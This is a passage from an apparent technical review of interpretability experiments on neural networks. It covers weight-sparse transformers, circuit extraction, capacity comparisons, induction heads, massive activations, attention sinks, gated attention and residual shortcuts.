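- They masked the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that mattered most to a BagNet with 17-pixel patches. VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15, and that of the deeper DenseNet-169 to 0.33. Squares chosen by the best of four standard methods, which had access to each network's internals, left 0.16 and 0.42.

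The first two tests are weak evidence, because any two good classifiers will tend to agree on the scores and find the same classes hard. Masking parts separately and together is more informative, because it checks for the property that the constraint imposes. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet, and deeper networks less so, whereas the BagNets' accuracy alone would have suggested the same conclusion about all of them. The scrambling algorithm doesn't work on ResNets and DenseNets, so that test covers only VGG-16.

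### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero.

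They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A circuit is the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream) that can still do the task when every other node is fixed at its average activation. Its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting those nodes. At the same loss on the task, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the string ends.

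Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than an equally capable dense one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

A small circuit may be able to do a task without being the circuit the full sparse model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of three tasks. One of the other tasks used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two people have opposite genders, so two rules give the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the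 second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Many of the 77 successful extractions produced circuits that were nearly always wrong on those sentences, so these circuits followed the second rule.

Drori also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version of the task took about 10 nodes. Normalization is part of the problem, because removing nodes shrinks the vector in the residual stream and LayerNorm then amplifies whatever remains. When Drori kept LayerNorm's divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Drori attributes the problem to the extraction method, not to sparse training itself.

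In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They set individual weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Part of this difference may come from measurement, since a single weight in a dense model usually has so little effect that any rule for it is hard to confirm.

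Sparse weights do not guarantee simple computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% of the weights from trained vision transformers and fine-tuned them, restoring accuracy to within a few points of the original. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then extracted a circuit, the set of nodes behind the model's decision. These circuits averaged 15% of all nodes in the dense model and were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger in the main pruned models. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights as the dense model's, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Circuits were also slightly larger in a dense model given the same kind of fine-tuning, so pruning did not cause all of the growth.

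These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who removed far more weights and did so while training from scratch. But a network can satisfy a constraint on its weights and keep its accuracy without using fewer neurons for each decision.

### Does the dense network do the same thing?

Gao and colleagues offer three links between their sparse models and ordinary dense ones. One is that the tokens sparse models predict poorly are largely the ones dense models predict poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different seeds. This is weak evidence about their circuits, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

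A successful prediction provides a better link between sparse and dense models. One sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. The dense models may average in the same way, though other attention mechanisms could also weaken as the text gets longer.

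The most direct link between the sparse and dense models uses bridges, learned maps that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one trained alongside it. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quote, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change in another task had a smaller effect. These interventions act on the dense model, so they are evidence about what it uses. The evidence is limited because there were only two interventions, both on hand-picked nodes, and training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one.

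Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for shared circuits in models that had no such training. They trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They then listed the ten most important groups of connections in the dense version and in a version where 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap (groups on both lists, divided by groups on either) was 0.16, about what chance would give. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap exceeded chance.

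The ten most important attention heads seemed to overlap far more, at 0.67, but many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in the order it listed them. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. Low overlap doesn't prove that the algorithms differ, because head 5 in one network may do what head 9 does in another, but it does mean that the two models' similar behavior is not evidence of a shared circuit.

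Researchers can also study the dense network without training a constrained one. Besides the grammar circuit described earlier, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in an ordinary language model that represent the state a city is in when the model works out that state's capital. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer. A more ambitious aim, described in the online interpretability journal Transformer Circuits Thread, is to identify the connections in a dense model that are irrelevant or harmful and exist only because features share dimensions. Removing them would leave a sparse model that reflects the circuits the dense one uses.

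### The same function in a wide layer and a narrow one

If a network still performs well after a feed-forward layer is narrowed, the layer's original representation was not necessarily low-dimensional. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories, with feed-forward layers that keep the K largest activations and set the others to zero. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each of these layers and uses only 8 of them per token.

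A language model was used to test whether the neurons had clear meanings. For each of 100 neurons, it wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 67% for those in one with as many neurons, so neither a difference in loss nor the larger width can explain most of the gain.

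Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one wider, sparse layer. The dense layer did this fairly well, with a normalized error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. Someone who knew only that 1,024 neurons were enough might wrongly conclude that the sparse layer had at most 1,024 features, because the dense layer represented many more than that in superposition.

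The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't show that neurons in ordinary models are compressed versions of sparse ones, because the researchers supplied the sparse layer. They also trained the narrow layer only to match outputs, and a small average error can still hurt predictions, as it did with Whipp's linear map.

### Equal by which measure?

When a constrained network does worse, lost capacity is an obvious explanation, so researchers try to compare networks of equal capacity. But no single number measures capacity, as four versions of a feed-forward layer illustrate, ignoring biases. Each takes a vector of the given width and returns one of the same width.

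| Layer | Width | Neurons | Weights stored | Nonzero weights | Nonzero weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 400 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| A: 1% of weights nonzero | 100 | 400 | 80,000 | 800 | 800 |
| B: 1% of weights nonzero, wider | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| C: 10% of neurons active | 100 | 4,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 |

Layer A has the same width and number of stored weights as the dense layer, but only a hundredth as many nonzero weights. If A performs worse, the loss of capacity is enough to explain the difference.

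Layer B has as many nonzero weights as the dense layer but is ten times wider. Training also determines where B's nonzero weights go, a freedom the dense layer lacks. Specifying 80,000 positions out of 8 million takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the weight's value. Gao and colleagues likewise point out that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is strictly more expressive. Chips designed for dense matrices gain almost nothing from scattered zeros, so in practice running B takes about as much compute as running a dense layer with 8 million weights.

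Layer C uses as many weights per token as the dense layer but stores ten times as many. The table leaves out the work of choosing which neurons are active, which can cancel the saving.

The measures also conflict in real experiments. A BagNet has fewer weights than ResNet-50 because it replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which have a ninth as many weights. Yet Brendel and Bethge report that it processed 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because its layers shrink the image less.

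### Equal compute and sparsely gated linear neurons

Matching a sparse and a dense network by compute can make the dense one unrealistically small. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies layers that divide their neurons into groups, called experts, and choose a few for each token. In one comparison, both networks used 12 neurons per token, so the dense layer had only 12 neurons in total. Perplexity was 304.5 for the sparse model and 306.0 for the dense model. With 48 neurons per token, it was 298.9 and 302.2. The paper notes that nobody would deploy such narrow layers and treats a comparison at equal parameters as the proper one, but that comparison gives the dense model more computation per token. Equal compute is the right match for finding out which design is more efficient, and equal parameters for finding out what a network loses by using only part of itself at a time.

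Schug (2026) made the experts as small as possible in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*. Each expert is a single neuron with no activation function, and the layer picks 8 at a time from a very large pool. A separate gating network scores the neurons with little computation by combining two short lists of scores; two lists of 1,000 are enough for a million neurons. The layer can make several such selections in parallel, but in the largest models each token still uses less than 0.1% of the feed-forward weights.

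Schug trained transformers with this layer and with four alternatives: an ordinary GELU layer, SwiGLU, a standard mixture of experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. At each of four budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, Schug trained several sizes of every design, up to 4 billion parameters, on as much text as the budget allowed. The new layer was competitive with or better than the alternatives at every budget. However, designs given the same budget can take different amounts of time to train, because current hardware handles dense layers more efficiently.

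Adding an activation function to the neurons made the model worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without one, 20.6 with Swish (another name for SiLU), 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. Schug suggests that selecting the neurons supplies enough nonlinearity by itself. The layer also multiplies each neuron's output by the neuron's gating score. Both are weighted sums of the same input, so their product is nonlinear, much as in SwiGLU. Because the design replaces the nonlinearity of the activation function, the result doesn't show that ordinary networks can do without one.

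In a small model trained on children's stories, Schug also found that related words, such as characters' names, tended to select similar sets of neurons. When Schug replaced the gating scores in sentences such as "The turtle was slow" with those from a sentence about something else, the prediction moved partway toward the other sentence's adjective. This is direct evidence about how the new design works, but it isn't evidence about GELU networks, which have no such gating scores to replace.

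### Why a curve says more than one matched pair

Different designs perform best at different parameter counts. In Schug's comparison, sparse designs tended to need more parameters than dense ones to make the best use of a given budget. Comparing them at the same parameter count could therefore have favored either kind, depending on the count.

Gao and colleagues also varied size and sparsity separately. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and made more of them zero, the loss rose and the circuits shrank. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and increased the total, both the loss and the circuits improved. Comparing only one sparse model with one dense model would not have separated these two effects.

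The 35 models trained by Korznikov and colleagues make it possible to put a price on sparsity. They combined seven widths with five limits on the number of active neurons, one of which was no limit at all, and fitted the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of feed-forward neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of active neurons. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss. It implies that cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and that making the layer about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. Two models of equal width would show that sparsity has a cost. If the sparser one were 2.3 times wider, they would show no cost.

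A curve also shows how the gap changes with size. If a steady increase in size makes up for the constraint, as it does here, lost capacity is a plausible explanation for the gap. If the gap widens in larger models, as it did for SoLU without the extra LayerNorm, a simple shortage of neurons is a less likely cause. The network may be missing a representation it needs, or it may be training badly. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the curve doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The loss also doesn't show whether the wider models still solve the task in the same way, and in modular addition they sometimes did not.

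## Building in a function to see whether the network stops improvising it

A supply experiment adds a function to a network's architecture, whereas most of the experiments so far removed or restricted something. Researchers use it when they suspect that a network has developed some internal structure to make up for a function its architecture lacks. They build that function in, train the new design, and check whether the structure still forms. If they are right, it should not form, and performance should hold.

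That prediction is less likely to come true by accident than a predicted drop in performance. Lost capacity and poor training can both lower a score, but they seldom make one particular structure disappear while the score stays the same. The researcher also has to look inside both networks, which the argument from performance doesn't require. The test still needs an exclusion premise, that the new part affects the structure only by supplying the missing function.

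### Smeared keys

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, then dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The head adds up the value vectors.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability. To do this, the head has to find a token by the token just before it. In a one-layer model, a key depends only on its own token, so it contains no information about the previous one. In a deeper model, a head in an earlier layer can first copy that information forward. Ordinary transformers therefore need at least two layers to form induction heads.

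In 2022, a team at Anthropic used this limit to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict text better the more of it the model has read. The team measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with two or more layers, this difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor induction heads. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because a second layer adds much more than induction heads.

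The team then supplied only the missing ingredient, by letting each head blend every key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that is set during training. This adds 12 numbers to a one-layer model with 12 heads, a negligible increase in size. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, the two-layer models might instead have made part of the improvement early and the rest at the usual time.

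The team tried smeared keys only in one- and two-layer models, with one training run each, and rated the evidence for large models as weak. The experiment suggests that access to the previous token is enough to produce the jump, but larger models may also have other mechanisms. The team relied more on ablation to find out whether trained models depend on induction heads. Switching these heads off removed almost all in-context learning from small models without feed-forward modules.

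### Massive activations and attention sinks

Smeared keys made an ability appear, whereas researchers studying attention sinks predict that a structure will disappear. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many positions, regardless of its meaning. It is often the first token in the text, and it usually has massive activations too.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer are massive. They occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. In GPT-2 only the first token has them, which explains the unusually long vector that Baroni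 and colleagues had to work around.

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. Setting the massive ones to their average over other texts left perplexity at 5.47. The model evidently needs large values in those places, but they can be the same for every text, like a bias.

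Normalization turns such a value into something attention can use. Take two tokens whose vectors share one huge entry and differ everywhere else, and apply RMSNorm with gains of 1:

- (1000, 2, −1, 3) becomes about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006)
- (1000, −3, 2, 1) becomes about (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002)

The outputs are nearly the same, so a head computes nearly the same key and value from both, and it can receive nearly the same vector whenever it attends to such a token. In LLaMA2-7B, the contributions from these tokens were almost identical for all later tokens and very similar across texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues inferred that models create massive activations to add a bias to the output of attention, because the standard design doesn't include one.

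### An extra key and value for each head

To test this, they gave each head a trainable key k′ and value v′ that belong to no token:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) · [V; v′ᵀ]

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and the brackets append the new key and value to the others. They trained three versions of GPT-2, one with this change, one without it, and one with a learned extra token at the start of every text. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04 (labeled a perplexity in the paper, but evidently a loss). Massive activations disappeared only from the model with the added keys and values. In that model, most of the attention went to the added keys, even in the first layer.

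This looks like a textbook success, but the change supplied more than a bias. For a single query q, let p be the weight on the added key:

p = exp(q·k′/√d) / (exp(q·k′/√d) + exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₙ/√d))

The other weights shrink by a common factor to make room for it, so

output = (1 − p) · (ordinary attention output) + p · v′

Only v′ is constant. Its weight p depends on the query, so the head can scale down its ordinary output for some tokens but not others. If p is 0.9, the head keeps only a tenth of that output. The network has therefore gained both a bias and a way to scale down its ordinary output, and the disappearance of massive activations doesn't show which of the two it had been missing.

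Sun, Chen and colleagues also tried three other additions, and massive activations formed with all of them. One added v′ to each head's output, which should have been enough if the model lacked only a constant. Another kept the extra key and value but fixed both at zero, which gives a head somewhere to put unwanted attention but no learned key or bias. This is the modified softmax that Kaul and colleagues used. The third gave every query and key one extra entry. Together, these failures count against the simplest form of the bias hypothesis, but the successful version is still compatible with the model needing both a constant bias and somewhere to put unwanted attention.

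### A remedy that works in one model

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test with GPT-2 and again found much smaller activations. However, their altered model did worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Validation loss alone would not have shown this difference, so whether a change appears to hurt performance can depend on the measure.

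They then trained versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

| Version | Largest activation | Median activation | Average accuracy on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Added keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Weight rescaling with added keys and values | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |

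Owen and colleagues report that the added keys and values failed here, since the largest activation barely changed. But the median rose, so the largest activation fell from about 1,770 times the median to about 490 times. That is below the usual threshold of 1,000, so by that criterion the remedy worked. Before running a supply experiment, researchers need to choose how they will measure both disappearance and performance.

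The attention patterns suggest that the model used the new keys in only some of its layers. Attention concentrated on them in layers 3 to 6, then returned to the start-of-text token in later layers. Attending to that token may serve a function that the added keys can't. Or perhaps they could serve it, and training settled on the old solution anyway.

Weight rescaling, which keeps the spread of the weights near a target during training, cut the largest activation by a factor of six without adding anything to attention. Massive activations can therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to a missing function, so their disappearance in GPT-2 is weaker evidence that they were substituting for one.

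Models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero in LLaMA-3.2-1B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9 to over 6,000. The same intervention raised it from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and left it at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B. They found no reliable way to predict which models' performance the intervention would harm.

### Gates that can close and gates that can't

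If the volume control is what matters, supplying one directly should remove sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate:

gated output = sigmoid(W · x) · (attention output)

Here x is the current token's normalized vector and W is a set of trained weights. The gate lies between 0 and 1, so a value near 0 can shut off a head that has nothing useful to add, without the head having to attend to a sink. In their main version, each number in the head's output has its own gate. They compared several designs in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

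| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

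The last two rows are negative controls. One gate is the same for every input, so it can't close for one token and open for another. The other responds to the input but is limited to values above 0.5, so it can never close. Both are in the same place as the successful gate, but most of the attention on the first token remained. The gate on the values was only partly effective. It responds to the input too, but it depends on the token a head attends to rather than the current token. Sinks nearly vanished only when a gate could shut off each head based on the current token, as expected if the function of sinks is to let a head do nothing.

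The gates also improved perplexity, so they did more than replace sinks. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the improvement. Sixteen additional query heads added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity only to 5.953, while one gate per head added 1.6 million and lowered it to 5.792. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity. In ordinary attention, only a weighted sum separates the matrix that computes the values from the one that processes the head's output, so the two amount to a single linear map. Putting RMSNorm between them, which is nonlinear and adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

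The gate that couldn't close helps separate the two effects, because it achieved nearly half of the full improvement in perplexity while hardly changing attention on the first token. Nonlinearity alone therefore doesn't remove sinks. However, the table measures attention only on the first token, so it would miss a sink that had moved to another token.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

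The gate on the values left much of the sink but cut the largest activation to 125, which suggests that sinks don't need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) examined this more systematically in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one aspect of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

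| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normalization before each module) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each module | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
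| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate that depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Gate that depends only on the token's initial vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Perplexity stays close to 10 in all these models, while the internal measures vary enormously. A comparison of scores would have found almost nothing.

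The changes to normalization nearly eliminate massive activations but leave sinks about as common as before. An extra normalization after each module limits what that module can add to the residual stream, so no single module can write a value in the thousands. Dynamic Tanh treats each number separately, so it should also have prevented sinks if they depended on turning a huge activation into a constant vector. Instead, sinks became more common, and the model still made the first token the sink by some other means. Owen and colleagues saw the same in their smaller model, though with weaker sinks.

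The last row shows the reverse. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues counted training errors only on tokens with at least a thousand or so tokens of context, sinks became much rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold. They take this as evidence that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text by reducing the influence of distant tokens, which would be less useful to a model trained only on long contexts. The change also affects the training signal in other ways, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that sinks and large activations can be separated.

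One network with sinks but no massive activations is enough to refute the claim that sinks require massive activations, whatever else the change did to the network, so no exclusion premise is needed. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, where the two occur together and sinks may well depend on massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that they do, because normalization makes the first token's vector nearly constant, and heads can then easily learn to tell its key from all others.

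The same paper shows that the part that produces a structure in one network may not be necessary for it. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations come from one or two early feed-forward modules, where SwiGLU multiplies two large sums. Yet activations still reached 3,369 in models with GELU, and more than 600 even in models with linear feed-forward modules or with attention in place of every feed-forward module. Without an efficient amplifier, the large values built up over several layers.

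### Sinks depend on how well training went

Sinks also depend on ordinary training settings. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, most settings that harmed training made sinks rarer. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8 and lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 18.6%. Training on twice as much text lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. One exception was keeping the learning rate high until the end, which raised both perplexity, to 10.7, and the sink ratio, to 56.8%.

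An architecture change that makes a network train badly could therefore remove sinks without supplying the function they served. The gates don't have this problem, since they nearly eliminated sinks at a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1. A test of head size is harder to interpret. Shrinking the vectors in each head from 128 numbers to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1%, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute to a lack of room to separate the sink's key from other keys. But perplexity also rose to 11.3, so poorer learning may account for some of the drop. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the model with the low learning rate had an even worse perplexity and more sinks.

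Massive activations didn't track training quality in the same way. Without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the largest activation exceeded 12,000, while perplexity got slightly worse and sinks became rarer.

### When softmax forces a sink

Gated models do well without sinks, but a short proof shows that, for at least some tasks, sinks are not an accident of training.

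Suppose an attention head must add nothing for certain tokens and something useful for others. Its output is a weighted sum of value vectors, with softmax weights that are positive and sum to 1. If the nonzero value vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them gives zero unless every weight is zero, then the output can be exactly zero only if all the weight goes to tokens whose value vector is zero. Softmax always gives the other tokens some weight, so a real head can only come close, by putting almost all its attention on tokens whose value vector is close to zero. If there is only one such token, it receives almost all the attention, which makes it a sink.

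When a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, the value vectors can't all be linearly independent, so they could cancel out. But the head would need a different set of attention weights for each text to make them cancel. A single empty token is a much simpler solution.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a related result that starts from the sink. If a share of at least 1 − ε of a head's attention goes to one token, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then that token's value can be no longer than

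(δ + ε · V) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 5, the limit is 0.37. They also trained a single head to output zero for tokens on one side of a dividing line and to copy the tokens on the other side. In all the runs they tested, the head learned to use a sink with a value near zero, although cancellation might have worked too.

The proof assumes that the head's output is a plain softmax average. A gate breaks that assumption because it can multiply any output by zero. The proof is therefore consistent with the gated models and explains why they can do without a sink. In an ungated network, a sink may be the only practical way for a head to do nothing. A gated network that performs as well without a sink has a substitute, as with the Clock and the Pizza, except that here the researchers supplied it.

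### One attention pattern, two functions

The proof also leaves open whether real sinks serve this purpose. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens and let each token attend to all the others. They distinguish two functions that look the same on a map of attention weights:

- In a no-op, the sink's value is close to zero, so heads that attend to it add almost nothing.
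- In a broadcast, the sink's value is of ordinary size, so all the tokens that attend to it receive roughly the same vector.

Both kinds appeared in one model, DINOv2. To confirm that they work differently, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final patch representations. Setting the value to zero barely changed these representations for no-op sinks but disrupted them for broadcast sinks. Giving a no-op sink the value of an ordinary token also disrupted them, as expected if the heads rely on that value being near zero.

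Replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so these sinks apparently broadcast much the same value for every image. This is close to the constant bias that Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed, whereas the gates supply the no-op. The added key and value can do both, which may be why they succeeded in GPT-2 where a plain constant did not.

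The distinction matters when researchers try to remove sinks. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with a gate on attention, an extra pathway that gathers information from the whole image and sends it to every patch, or both.

| Version | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
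| Gate and global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, as predicted, and made broadcast sinks about forty times as common. The total rose from 0.34 to 3.80, so someone who counted all sinks together might have concluded that sinks are unrelated to gating. With the pathway but no gate, broadcast sinks fell to 0.04 per image, but accuracy also fell to 54.9%.

These results don't carry over directly to language models, where gates nearly eliminated attention to the first token. The vision models train on a different task, and their sinks can form at any patch. But Qiu and colleagues didn't sort sinks by function, and a gated language model may also broadcast from somewhere other than its first token.

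### Registers, and a pathway that goes unused

Some vision transformers include registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image. Their designers meant them to hold information about the image as a whole. In DINOv2 with registers, most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches went to the registers instead. Fesser and colleagues found that these new sinks fell into the same two groups as the old ones, so the registers had moved both functions without replacing either.

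Sun, Chen and colleagues had already doubted that registers collect information about the image. They replaced the contents of every register, at every layer, with an average over 10,000 images, and the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. The massive activations had moved from the patches into one of the four registers, so someone who looked only at the patches would have mistaken this for a successful supply experiment.

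A network can also fail to use a function that researchers build in. In a toy version of the broadcast task, a two-layer transformer had to find one token and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. Fesser and colleagues gave it the global pathway, which can do this without a sink. The sink still formed in training, and up to 91% of attention in the second layer went to one token, the same as without the pathway. When they also penalized the part of attention's output that was the same for all tokens, the maximum fell to 6%, with a similar error on the task. Disabling the pathway now removed the shared signal, while disabling attention had little effect.

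If a structure remains after the function is built in, the network may still have been using it for that function. In the toy task, both solutions were available, and nothing in the task favored the new one during training. The same could be true of the Llama model in which the added keys and values failed. A penalty can push a network toward the new route, but if the structure then disappears, the penalty itself may be the cause, so the disappearance is weaker evidence that the structure served that function. Disabling each route in turn, as Fesser and colleagues did, shows which one the network is using.

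### From the new network back to the old one

The best-supported causal claim in this line of work is that sinks in language models partly serve as gates. Two teams found, in models of different designs with up to 15 billion parameters, that input-dependent gates for each head or channel nearly eliminate sinks but fixed gates don't. The purpose of massive activations is much less clear. They disappear when researchers supply a key and value, but also when researchers change the normalization, even though that supplies no bias. Massive activations might help build sinks, and disappear when the network has an easier way to build them or when its design makes large values impossible.

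Applying these conclusions to ordinary networks requires direct evidence from those networks' own activations. Tests that set massive activations to zero or to their average provide some, though the results differ between models. For sinks, the best such evidence comes from the vision transformers in which Fesser and colleagues altered the sinks' values. Altering sinks' values in a language model, before and after adding a gate, would show whether the sinks that disappear are the ones that had been letting heads do nothing.

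## When the changed network could compute the answer but does not learn it

A changed network can score worse because it lacks capacity or because it trains badly. The worse score is evidence about what the design can represent only when a lack of capacity caused it.

### A deep network that could have copied a shallow one

The standard example of a design that trains badly comes from image classification. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained "plain" networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. On ImageNet, a 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, while an 18-layer network misclassified 27.94%. The deeper network also made more errors on the training images throughout training, so overfitting does not explain its higher validation error.

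Capacity can't explain the result either. Copying the shallow network's layers into the deep one and setting the extra layers to pass on their input unchanged would produce the same outputs. Some setting of the deep network's weights therefore performs at least as well as the shallow network, but training found a worse one. The problem remained when He and colleagues trained for three times as long. They also found that the gradients did not become very small, so vanishing gradients, a common problem in deep networks, are an unlikely cause.

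Their remedy was a shortcut that adds the input x of each pair of layers to the pair's output:

output = F(x) + x

A shortcut adds the layers' input x to their output F(x), so the layers only have to make F(x) zero to pass x on unchanged. Adding shortcuts, which required no extra weights, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's. Transformers use the same kind of shortcut in the residual stream.

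Shortcuts also change which functions the layers can compute, so the 3.5-point gap between the two 34-layer networks could partly reflect a difference in capacity. The two plain networks give clearer evidence of a training problem, because the deeper one could match the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged.

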